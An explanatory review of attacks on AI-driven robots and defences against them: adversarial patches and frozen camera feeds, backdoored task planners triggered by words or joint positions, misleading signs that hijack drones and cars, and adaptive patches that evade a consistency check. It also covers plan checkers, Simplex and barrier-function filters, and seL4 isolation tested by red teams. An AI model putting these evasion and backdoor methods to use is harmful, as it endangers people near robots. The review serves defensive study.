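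*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the camera picture with the robot's own movement. A still picture is normal when the arm is still, but suspect when the joint sensors report that the arm has moved. When Yu and colleagues replayed a frozen picture to a simulated robot, their system determined that it could not recover and brought the arm to a controlled stop in every trial.

The system tries to repair milder problems. It raised the success rate from 49% to 90% when a pattern was laid over part of the picture, and from 76% to 86% when pictures were delayed. To repair an overlaid picture, the system compares it with an earlier clean one, and Yu and colleagues always gave the robot a clean start. If the pattern were there from the first frame, the system would have no clean picture to use for comparison.

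After a system rejects a camera's picture, it can mark that camera as missing so that the model ignores its input. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this. Its method, MINT, can also replace the missing picture with a predicted one, but only while the prediction passes certain checks. For example, when the scene cameras are lost, MINT also predicts the wrist camera's view and compares it with the real one. If the two differ too much, it stops using the predicted scene for the rest of the attempt. The method improved success for both π0.5 and GR00T in simulation. However, the model always received a signal in the tests showing which camera was missing, and an attacker who replays old pictures would not provide that signal.

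### Checking the picture against the joints

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) addresses pictures that are up to date but contain an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead the model. It focuses on patches that transfer, meaning an attacker can design one on a public model and use it on private versions of that model performing unfamiliar tasks.

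Such a patch can't rely on any particular object, because the objects change from task to task, but the robot is always present. Wang and colleagues found that transferable patches distort how the model represents the robot. Some produce features resembling a second, phantom arm, while others suppress the features of the real arm. *VLA-Hijack* (2026), which presents a patch of the suppressing kind, adds separate support by reporting that patches designed only to cause wrong movements come to resemble the joints of a robot arm.

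A patch cannot change the joint angles, so the joints provide something to compare the picture with. The defence has four steps.

The program uses the joint readings and the manufacturer's 3D shapes to calculate where the robot's wrist, palm and gripper are. It then uses the camera's known position and lens properties to calculate where these parts should appear in the picture. The model's visual encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares, and the program marks the squares that should contain the robot.

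**Find where the model perceives the robot.** The encoder produces a list of features for each square. From 1,000 clean pictures for each group of tasks, Wang and colleagues worked out what the features of robot squares and background squares typically look like, and how much they vary. Each new square k gets a score:

robot-likeness of k = distance from typical background − distance from typical robot

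The program converts these scores into shares πₖ that add up to 1, with the largest shares going to the most robot-like squares.

**Measure the gap.** Let dₖ be the distance from square k to the nearest square where the robot should be. Then

gap = √(sum of πₖ × dₖ²)

Suppose 95% of the robot-likeness is where it should be and 5% is two squares away. The gap is √(0.05 × 4) ≈ 0.45. If a patch moves 40% of it to a spot eight squares from the robot and the rest is where it should be, the gap rises to √(0.4 × 64) ≈ 5.1.

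If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program calculates which squares of the image contribute most to it, excluding the area where the robot should be. It masks the square that contributes most so that the encoder can't use it, then measures the gap again. It continues until the gap is small enough or it has masked the maximum number of squares.

### How well the joint check works

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on two models, OpenVLA and π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. They set the threshold without using any attacks. The check then detected 97.8% of attacked pictures on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean pictures. A false alarm only masks a few squares of the picture, and success on clean pictures hardly changed. The OpenVLA rate, about one false alarm in 59 clean pictures, would be intolerable if each one stopped the robot.

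How the joint check compares with other defences depends on the attack. On π0, a method that looks for unusual features was slightly better than the joint check at detecting printed patches. But when Wang and colleagues added a picture of a second, natural-looking robot arm to the scene, that method became much less reliable and most of the others did little better than chance. The joint check still worked well because the second arm, though it looked normal, was in the wrong place.

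Masking also restored most of the lost performance. Attacks cut OpenVLA's success rate to 0–10%, and masking raised it to 40–75%, compared with 53–78% without an attack. The patch from *VLA-Hijack* cut π0's success rate to 8–40%, and masking restored it to 82–97%. Two of the other patches did little harm to π0 on several groups of tasks, so high success against those patches is weaker evidence that masking works.

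OpenVLA controlled a real WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the check detected the patch in all 20 trials and the arm succeeded in 16.

These attacks were not designed to get past the check, so Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One penalised the patch for changing the features of the real robot. The other assumed full knowledge of the defence and penalised the patch for increasing the gap:

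patch objective = cause wrong movements, with a penalty of λ × gap

They varied the weight λ. With a small λ, the patch still disrupted the robot, but the check detected it. With a large λ, the patch became hard to detect but caused barely more failures than a patch of random noise. The attack that tried to leave the robot's features unchanged also lost most of its effect as it changed them less.

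This is much better evidence than a test against attacks not adapted to the defence, and it supports the idea that these patches work by disturbing the model's perception of the robot. The evidence is still limited because both adaptive attacks were variations on one existing patch, tested on one model and one group of simulated tasks. Neither used another way of misleading the arm, such as moving the box.

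### Attacks that leave the robot's image intact

A gap between the joint readings and the picture shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Wang and colleagues assume that the joint readings can be trusted. If an attacker falsified them, the program would look for the robot in the wrong place, treat a true picture as false and start masking it. An attacker who could replay an old picture together with the joint readings recorded at the same moment would produce no gap, although the false joint readings would probably disturb the motion controller too.

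An attack can also succeed when the sensors are accurate. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues describe an attack called State Backdoor, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a particular starting position of the joints triggers a harmful movement. The joint readings are correct and match the camera image, so the check has nothing to detect.

The camera must also be where the program expects it. Wang and colleagues found that the check usually detects a camera that has turned by 5 degrees, which is useful after someone bumps the mast. But a bumped camera should be recalibrated, and masking parts of an accurate picture could make matters worse.

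The check is best suited to a fixed scene camera. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the gripper appears in nearly the same place in every picture. A frozen wrist picture, the fault that π0.5 and GR00T handled worst, would therefore probably pass the check. A patch on the arm might also pass, because the formula counts robot-like features in the expected area as correct and the masking step doesn't mask that area. When Wang and colleagues moved patches around the picture, the closest positions they reported were at least one square away from the robot.

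Wang and colleagues acknowledge the largest gap, which is that misleading text in the scene, or an attack on how the model perceives an object, can leave the image of the robot itself unchanged. The film on the warehouse robot's lens shifts the blue box ten centimetres to the left. If it doesn't shift the arm too, the joints and the picture agree, and the arm reaches for the wrong spot without triggering an alarm. Wang and colleagues reply that such an attack may require detailed knowledge of the task and may not transfer to others. That would deter someone who wants a single sticker that works on thousands of robots, but not someone who has watched this robot fetch the same boxes for a week.

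## Safety checks around a compromised model

Patches and frozen camera images mislead a model that works properly. A model can produce harmful actions even when every sensor is accurate, either because someone tampered with its training or because it follows misleading text in the scene. Comparing sensor readings can't detect these failures, so the robot needs a check on the model's output before the motors act on it.

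### Hidden triggers and misleading signs

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; accepted by the robotics conference IROS for 2026) demonstrates an attack that plants backdoors in task planners, which are language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. Many robots send their requests to a large model on a central server, along with a small set of parameters tuned for their own job. The attack corrupts those parameters but not the central model.

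When a request contained a trigger word, backdoored planners built on seven different models produced between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps the attacker wanted. Without a trigger, their plans almost never included a harmful step. Five of the planners also attempted six simulated household tasks, and all five did slightly better on average after the attack than before. Testing a planner on ordinary requests is therefore very unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In a demonstration, a real robot arm asked to serve an apple cut a toy hand with a toy knife.

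The success rate counts individual steps, including harmless ones such as finding a knife, but this makes little difference because the figures are so close to 100%. A bigger limitation is that all seven models were open and had at most 8 billion parameters.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with misleading text in view of a robot's camera and optimised the wording and colours to make the model follow them. The attack needed no access to the model's training or software. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives success rates of up to 95.5% for drones tracking a vehicle, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drones choosing where to land. The revised *CHAI* paper gives 72.8% for landing, and its detailed results for tracking reach only 92.5%.

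The table shows how often two models chose the action the attacker wanted. The first three rows use pictures that were not used to design the signs, and the last two come from a small robot car.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
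| Robot car, sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL made the attacker's intended driving choice a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign accounts for only part of the 51.3%. GPT-4o almost never made that choice without a sign. In a simulated landing with a moving drone, a sign diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

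Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Better text recognition alone won't solve the problem, because Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to it. In the robot car test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed. Detectors that compare a model's reasoning with its actions check for contradictions like this.

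A robot could ignore all text, or obey only authenticated instructions. Burbano and colleagues object that this fails in public places, where legitimate instructions can come from strangers, such as a road worker holding up a sign. The objection is weaker in a warehouse, where orders can arrive over an authenticated link and the robot never needs to treat a sign as an order. But the robot still has to read labels on boxes, which an attacker can print.

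### Checking the plan before the robot moves

RoboGuard, the plan checker introduced earlier, comes from Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, a designer writes safety rules in ordinary language and describes the actions the robot can take.
2. During operation, a separate language model receives a map of the places and objects around the robot. It never sees the user's request. It reasons through each rule and writes temporal-logic formulas for the current scene.
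3. A conventional program turns the formulas into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan breaks a formula, the program substitutes one that satisfies them all.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the third step always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas. An unsafe plan can therefore get through only if the second step writes the wrong formulas or the map is wrong.

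RoboGuard was tested against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated environment. The strongest jailbreak succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and the robot could still do all its safe tasks. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of trials. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 jailbreaks worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it. In one set of tests, removing the reasoning from RoboGuard's second step raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

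These results are also promising for a backdoored planner, because RoboGuard checks the plan regardless of why it is harmful. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest RoboGuard as a possible defence but did not test it. In their attack, the corrupted parameters are outside the central model, so a checker could probably use the same central model safely if it did not load those parameters.

But the jailbreak tests let the attacker control only the request. An attacker who controls the planner can choose the plan itself and search for harms that the formulas don't cover. RoboGuard has such gaps, and Ravichandran and colleagues trace some of its failures to subtle distinctions, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

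Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, start checking earlier, at the request. In their system, SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards a request might create and matches them to safety templates written by people. A fixed set of rules then authorises the request, rejects it or asks for more information. For each authorised request, SafeGate compiles a contract with three parts:

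- Invariants must hold at every step.
- Guards must hold before a particular action.
- Abort conditions stop the robot immediately if they become true.

A program checks the plan against the contract by predicting the state after each step. A monitor repeats the checks as the robot works. If it halts the robot, it rejects every later action.

| System | Safe requests authorised | Unsafe requests authorised |
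|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| SELP, another rule-based system | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

RoboGuard's 39% is compatible with the 2.3% in its own tests. Obi and colleagues wrote the requests for their benchmark and judged every system on the request, whereas RoboGuard is designed to judge plans. SafeGate's 0% leaves out a third group of requests, which were too ambiguous to authorise safely without more information. SafeGate asked for that information in only 28% of these cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

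The benchmark measures the wrong thing for a compromised planner. The request to serve an apple was harmless apart from one odd word, and the harm first appeared in the plan, so a gate that reads only requests might well let the request through. The contract would then have to catch the hazard from the knife, but it covers only the hazards that SafeGate found when it analysed the request and the scene. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts on a real robot but give no success rates.

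*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system that checks each action just before the robot takes it. A vision-language model looks at the scene, the instruction and the proposed action, then writes a short rule as code, which an ordinary interpreter runs. The rule might block "turn on the microwave" if there is a fork inside. Other rules cover sequences, such as requiring the robot to turn a stove off within a set number of steps. The system reduced risky actions by 36.8% compared with the leading alternatives.

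RoboSafe relies on the camera picture, the model that writes the rules and a memory of its earlier judgements. A new rule can enter that memory if its code runs without errors, even if the rule is wrong. A sign that misled RoboSafe once could therefore affect its later decisions.

All three systems check named actions, such as "grab knife", but a VLA model produces movements. A plan verifier can correctly approve "put the blue box in the tote", and a compromised VLA model can then swing the arm at someone, so stopping that requires checking the motion itself.

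### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex design lets a robot use a controller that nobody has proved safe. This complex controller normally drives the robot, and a decision module switches between it and a simple safety controller that engineers have verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

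The decision module has to switch while the safety controller can still prevent an accident. Engineers therefore work out a recoverable set R, made up of the states from which the safety controller can keep the robot safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule, which shrinks this set by the furthest the state could move before the next check:

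use the complex controller if distance from the current state to the edge of R > L × T

otherwise use the safety controller

L is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and T is the time between checks.

Suppose the warehouse robot's base is heading for a shelf at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and its safety controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres to stop. With a check every 0.1 seconds, it could travel another 0.15 metres before the next one, so the module must switch to the safety controller when the shelf is 1.275 metres away. The braking is the same whether the dangerous command comes from a backdoor, a misleading sign or a programming error.

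But if the distance reading is a metre too long, the module switches when the shelf is only 0.275 metres away. The base brakes as designed but still hits the shelf at about 1.3 metres per second.

The trusted base of Simplex includes the state estimate, the decision module, the safety controller and the brakes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip to protect against malware in the complex controller.

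Verifying a safety controller is much harder for a humanoid or a robot lifting a patient, because braking may not be enough. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace verifying the controller in advance. Designers can then use a neural network as the backup controller, even one that sometimes outputs unsafe commands. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), designs of this kind check whole sequences of commands and fall back on a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time. These designs still need an accurate starting state and a good model of how the robot moves.

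### Correcting one command at a time

Simplex replaces the complex controller completely when it switches. An action filter can make a smaller correction. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which assigns a number to each state x. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. In a simple version, every command must satisfy

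rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the robot starts in a safe state and every command meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

The filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the one the model proposed:

minimise ‖u − u(model)‖², subject to the condition above

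If the model's command is already safe, the filter passes it unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive, so they suit a check that must run before every movement.

Consider a mobile base that can reach 2 metres per second and must stay at least 0.5 metres from a worker who is standing still. Let d be the distance to the worker and v the speed at which the base approaches. Then h = d − 0.5, and h falls at rate v. With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

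v ≤ 1 per second × (d − 0.5 metres)

At 1.5 metres, the filter limits the base to 1.0 metre per second. The limit falls towards zero as the base gets closer, so the base never comes within 0.5 metres, provided it can slow down as quickly as the limit requires.

Suppose the sensor always reads one metre too far. At a true distance of 1.5 metres, it reads 2.5 metres, and the filter allows 2.0 metres per second. When the base touches the worker, the sensor still reads one metre and the filter allows 0.5 metres per second. A base that started 1.5 metres away and always drove at the limit would hit the worker after about 1.4 seconds.

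The designer can subtract an error margin m from the reading before the filter uses it. For a constant sensor error e, the distance at which the filter stops the base is then

stopping distance = 0.5 + m − e

A negative result means a collision.

| Sensor error | Margin | Speed allowed at 1.5 m | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 m/s | Stops at 0.5 m |
| 1 m too far | None | 2.0 m/s | Collision at 0.5 m/s |
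| 1 m too far | 1 m | 1.0 m/s | Stops at 0.5 m |
| None | 1 m | 0 | Stops at 1.5 m |
| 2 m too far | 1 m | 2.0 m/s | Collision at 0.5 m/s |

A one-metre margin restores the original limit exactly, but the base then stops a metre early when the sensor is accurate. That may be acceptable in an open aisle but would be useless for a robot that has to reach a shelf. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cites work on "measurement-robust" barrier functions, which build an allowance for sensor error into the condition.

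Choosing the margin requires a limit on the error. Calibration provides one for an uncompromised sensor, but an attacker can exceed it, as the last row shows. The estimation methods described earlier could provide a limit that holds under attack if few enough sensors give false readings. The separate short-range scanner suggested earlier would also allow a smaller margin near people and shelves.

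### What a filter for a VLA model has to trust

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to π0.5, one of the VLA models in the camera tests. They report that it improved the collision-avoidance rate by more than 50% and task success by almost 10% in 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

They also prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, but only if the robot has identified the obstacle correctly and fully enclosed it in a simple 3D shape. To do this, a vision-language model uses the instruction and the picture to name the single most critical obstacle, and a second model finds that object in the picture. Depth measurements then give its position, and the program discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors before fitting an ellipsoid around the main cluster.

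The filter's mathematics is sound, but the filter's input comes from a vision-language model, the same type of model that *CHAI* misled with signs. If the model names a milk carton as the main obstacle and overlooks a hand, the proof covers only the carton. The proof also applies only to the gripper, so the arm's elbow could still hit something.

The same problem can arise in a subtler way. *Your Model Already Knows* presents an "attention-guided" filter for VLA models. If a filter is guided by the attention of the model it is checking, meaning the parts of the input that the model weights most heavily, then a compromised model could misdirect it. The software diagram would show such a filter outside the model, but the filter would still depend on the model being trustworthy.

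Many VLA models output a sequence of movements at once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that filtering each movement separately suits these models poorly, so its method corrects the whole sequence together. In one real-world test, this steered an arm around a fragile bottle and let it finish the task. However, the standard filter that *LIBERO-Safety* starts from includes a slack term, which lets the filter break the safety condition, with a penalty, when it can't find a better command. This avoids leaving the filter without an answer, but it turns a firm limit into a preference. For a rule that protects people, it would be better to stop the robot if stopping is safe.

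### Does an outside filter make the compromise harmless?

The proof for a safety filter doesn't depend on where the proposed command came from, so the filter limits a backdoored model just as it limits an uncompromised one. If the filter's rule is right, the state is accurate and the filter runs on time, even an attacker with complete control of the model can't break the rule. This is a strong reason not to rely on trust in the model for preventing the harm that the rule describes, but it doesn't extend to other harms.

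But many harms don't break any rule about distance or speed. RoboGuard's tests included seven harmful behaviours. Three, colliding with a person, knocking over a shelf and entering an unsafe area, could break a geometric rule. The other four were blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone, searching for a weapon and finding the most harmful place for a bomb. A robot could do all four slowly, without touching anyone. The warehouse robot could likewise move smoothly while packing a leaking bottle of bleach with someone's food.

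Safety checks are also harder for a robot arm because it has to touch things to be useful. Hu and colleagues note that a filter that treats every object as an obstacle gets in the way of the task. Some part of the system must therefore decide which object the gripper may touch. If the compromised model decides, it can mark a person's hand as the target.

A forged state defeats the filter, as the one-metre error did. Misleading text is different because the camera image is still accurate. A drone with a separate detector for people could still detect them on a roof that a sign labels as safe. The sign would defeat that check only if the detector relied on a model that the text could mislead.

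Finally, Li and colleagues warn in their survey of VLA safety that a correct safety decision can be ineffective if it is delayed, and that a content filter can't undo a physical act. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, the arm received 20 commands a second. At that rate, a base travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres between commands. If a language model takes two seconds to review the scene, the base travels three metres before the review ends.

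### Fast limits and slower review

The usual response is to combine the two kinds of check. A simple filter enforces distance, speed and force limits on every command, while a slower model checks whether the action makes sense. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes one such system, SAFER, in which a separate language model reviews plans while barrier functions adjust the motor commands. Liu and colleagues, who counted the attacks and defences in robot research, still list the conflict between real-time limits and thorough semantic checks as an open problem.

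The two checks need to do more than run side by side. If the robot moves at full speed while the review is under way, the review may only identify the accident afterwards. A designer can avoid this by linking the robot's speed to the review time. Let T be the review time in seconds, b the braking rate and s the distance the robot can safely travel before it must have stopped. The speed v must satisfy

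v × T + v² / (2b) ≤ s

If a review takes two seconds and the robot has one metre of clear space and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its highest permitted speed is about 0.45 metres per second. Cutting the review to half a second would raise the limit to 1.0 metre per second. The fast filter can enforce this limit. It should also treat a late answer as a refusal, much as some Simplex designs fall back on a stored safe sequence.

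This works for motion that the robot can stop in time, but not for brief, irreversible acts such as cutting, pouring or letting go of a heavy object, however slowly the robot approaches. The robot should wait for approval before each of these acts.

The slower review can also give the fast filter better rules. *Your Model Already Knows* cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce semantic safety constraints. For the warehouse robot, a reviewer might decide that the area in front of an emergency exit must stay clear. The filter could then keep the robot's base out of that area, enforcing the new rule as quickly as the old ones. To limit the damage from a bad review, the reviewer should be able to add restrictions but never loosen the basic limits on speed, force and distance from people.

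Combining a semantic reviewer with physical checks is much stronger than using either alone, but a compromised model can still cause harm. The reviewer can miss a harm, as RoboGuard did in 5.2% of trials against its best-informed attacker. Physical checks remain necessary even when the reviewer is right about the plan, because a sensible-looking plan can still be physically unsafe, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of world models. The two checks can also fail together if they rely on the same false picture of the scene, or if the compromised model's software can alter them.

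## Compromised software and communication links

An action filter can limit a compromised model only if the model's software can't alter the filter. On an ordinary computer the software often can, because an attacker who breaks into one program may then take over the operating system and rewrite every other program on the machine. Designers prevent this through isolation, which means splitting the software into compartments and restricting what may pass between them.

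### How a microkernel separates programs

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the computer's memory and hardware. Linux has a large kernel that includes drivers for many devices, so a flaw in one driver can expose the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need that control and runs everything else as ordinary programs. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a microkernel called seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its small size let researchers prove, with a computer checking the proof, that the code does what its specification requires.

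seL4 divides the software into partitions, each with its own memory. A program can affect another partition only if it holds a capability, a token that names an object and what the holder may do with it, such as "send messages to partition B". The kernel stores these tokens itself, so programs can't forge them. Two of the proved properties matter most here:

- **Authority confinement:** no partition ever gains more permissions than the designers' policy gives it.
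- **Integrity:** whatever a program does, it can't change data that the policy doesn't let it change.

Suppose partition A has permission to send messages to B and no other permissions outside itself. An attacker with complete control of A can alter A, fill B's message buffer and wake B to read it, but can't touch anything else.

The research quadcopter in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* has a flight computer that runs the motors and a mission computer that handles the radio and camera. The camera software runs on the mission computer in a virtual machine, a complete copy of Linux confined to one partition. Its only connection to the rest of the mission computer is a message path to a partition that holds the encryption keys. The key partition passes camera data to the ground station, and it forwards commands to the flight computer only if they carry valid proof that they came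 from the ground station. An attacker in the camera software can therefore send false pictures, but has no path to the motors and can't read the keys needed to forge a command.

This leaves fewer components to trust, but the kernel, the key partition and the list of permitted paths must all be correct. For the warehouse robot, a designer could put the VLA model in one partition and the action filter in another, and give only the filter a path to the motor controller. A compromised model could then send the filter any movement command, but it couldn't rewrite the filter or bypass it.

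### Hacking a helicopter, before and after

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach on real aircraft in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly itself.

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that, at the start, a red team of professional hackers took over both the quadcopter and the helicopter. The hackers could break into the quadcopter in several ways, including through its unencrypted radio link. They took over the helicopter in less than an hour through configuration and memory problems in components from other suppliers, and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

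The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided the mission computer into partitions, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that rules out the memory errors hackers commonly exploit. On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers replaced the critical parts and left most of the old camera software and the data recorder in separate Linux partitions.

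Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team tested the vehicles at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases, and sat in on design meetings. Cofer and colleagues add that the team had all the design documents, analysis results, source code and finished programs. DARPA gave the team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and they failed. DARPA then gave them full administrator ("root") rights inside the camera partition, but they couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt anything beyond it.

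Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes an April 2017 demonstration with two quadcopter flights, in which attackers entered the camera software over Wi-Fi. On the version with a security flaw, they reached the memory that held the encryption keys, replaced the keys, locked out the ground station and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the rebuilt version, they found only blank memory. They then overloaded the camera's virtual machine until it crashed, which ended their own access. The drone kept flying under the ground station's control, and its operator restarted the camera within seconds. This is graceful degradation in the sense used here, because the drone lost its camera briefly but kept its protection throughout.

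### The attacks in flight

On 9 February 2017 the rebuilt Little Bird flew near Mesa, Arizona, while under cyberattack, with two test pilots on board according to DARPA. Rockwell Collins' report says a safety pilot could override the autonomous system at any time, which kept the flight safe whatever the new software did. The risk was therefore smaller than DARPA suggests when it presents the flight as a bet on the pilots' lives. The safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

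The flight included two attacks, and isolation stopped only the first. In that attack, an infected maintenance device plugged into the data recorder's USB port released a virus meant to fold the camera away. The attack worked on the original software, but on the rebuilt helicopter the virus could not leave the recorder's partition.

The second attack used false data. In one flight mode, the helicopter circles whatever point its camera is aimed at. Boeing altered the camera software to report a fixed point on a mountain outside the permitted area, as a dishonest supplier might. The kernel had no reason to block this point, because the camera software had permission to send aim points and this one was in the right format. A geofence kept the helicopter inside the permitted area by comparing its position and speed with the boundary and making it hold its position before it crossed. Like other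 action filters, the geofence needs a true position to work. Boeing had built both the attack and the geofence, so the flight is weak evidence of how the defence would handle false data that nobody had planned for.

DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2021 and invited anyone to break in. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that nobody succeeded. The hackers could do as they liked with the camera software, but the drone's flight functions were disabled for safety. An open challenge at a convention is also much easier to pass than six weeks of attacks by professionals who have read the source code.

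The red-team results are the strongest evidence in robotics that a defence can survive a known compromise. The attackers knew the design, started with access inside the vehicle, and had already defeated the original version. In their final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, they found no breach of isolation in any of the verified components they assessed.

DARPA overstates what was proved about the helicopter when it calls the hackers "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the full chain of proof was current only for a family of ARM processors, whereas the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel chip. The link between the kernel's proofs and the security of the whole aircraft was still informal, and the flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such a proof. The failed break-ins are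 therefore stronger evidence of the helicopter's security than the proofs are.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Cofer and colleagues assume that attackers can always jam the radio or flood the receiver with messages, so nobody can guarantee that a command will arrive. They also assume that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, so the aircraft has no straightforward defence if attackers steal that user's identity. According to Fisher, the researchers proved that the vehicle acts on every authenticated message it receives, which would include messages an attacker sends with a stolen key.

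The proofs also exclude hardware faults and timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes. The most important gap for robots is that a kernel can enforce which programs may send messages to which others but doesn't check whether a message is true or wise, as the false aim point showed.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, try to close part of this gap. They assume a stronger attacker, who controls both the ground station and the drone's network software. This attacker can send harmful commands that are correctly formatted and authenticated. For example, a common drone protocol has a command to open the parachute, which the autopilot would execute even while the drone was climbing.

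The design puts the network software in one seL4 partition and the flight software in another. A monitor called DATUM runs between them and checks each command against written rules. The parachute rule requires, among other things, that the drone isn't gaining height and is above a minimum altitude. The design needs both defences, because an attacker in the network software could route commands around the monitor if the partitions weren't isolated, and the kernel would deliver the parachute command as sent if there were no monitor.

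The monitor detected all three types of attack in the tests: opening the parachute at the wrong time, combining settings that are each within limits but unstable together, and sending the wrong number of waypoints. The measurements of its overhead come from simulations with two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4.

| Set-up | ArduPilot: message delay | PX4: message delay | ArduPilot: memory | PX4: memory |
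|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux alone | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| With isolation and monitor | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

Isolation causes nearly all of PX4's extra delay, and Amorim and colleagues attribute this to their simple method of passing messages between partitions. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels only 6 centimetres in the added time.

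The detection result is weaker than it looks because Amorim and colleagues wrote rules for three attacks and then tested the monitor on those same three attacks. A harmful command that no rule describes would still get through, such as an order to fly to a permitted place where the drone has no reason to go. The parachute rule also relies on the barometer, so an attacker who falsified the height reading could satisfy it. A strict rule can also forbid the right action. The researchers mention that a skilled pilot might open the parachute early on purpose to avoid a head-on crash.

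### From Bluetooth to the legs

Commercial robots often lack these barriers. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take over the Unitree G1, a humanoid that costs about $20,000. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that an attacker who starts within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the computer that moves the robot.

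According to Laflamme's write-up, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), an attacker could then tamper with perception and movement, replace the onboard AI models, and switch off collision detection, among other things. Collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms, depended on the Bluetooth software being secure, even though the two have unrelated functions.

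Isolation would have helped with some of these flaws. One was a memory error in the Bluetooth software, the kind of mistake that Ivory is designed to prevent and a partition can contain. Another was in Unitree's cloud service, which would unlock a robot's secret key for any logged-in customer without checking that they owned it. A partition on the robot can't fix that, because an attacker with the real key looks like the owner.

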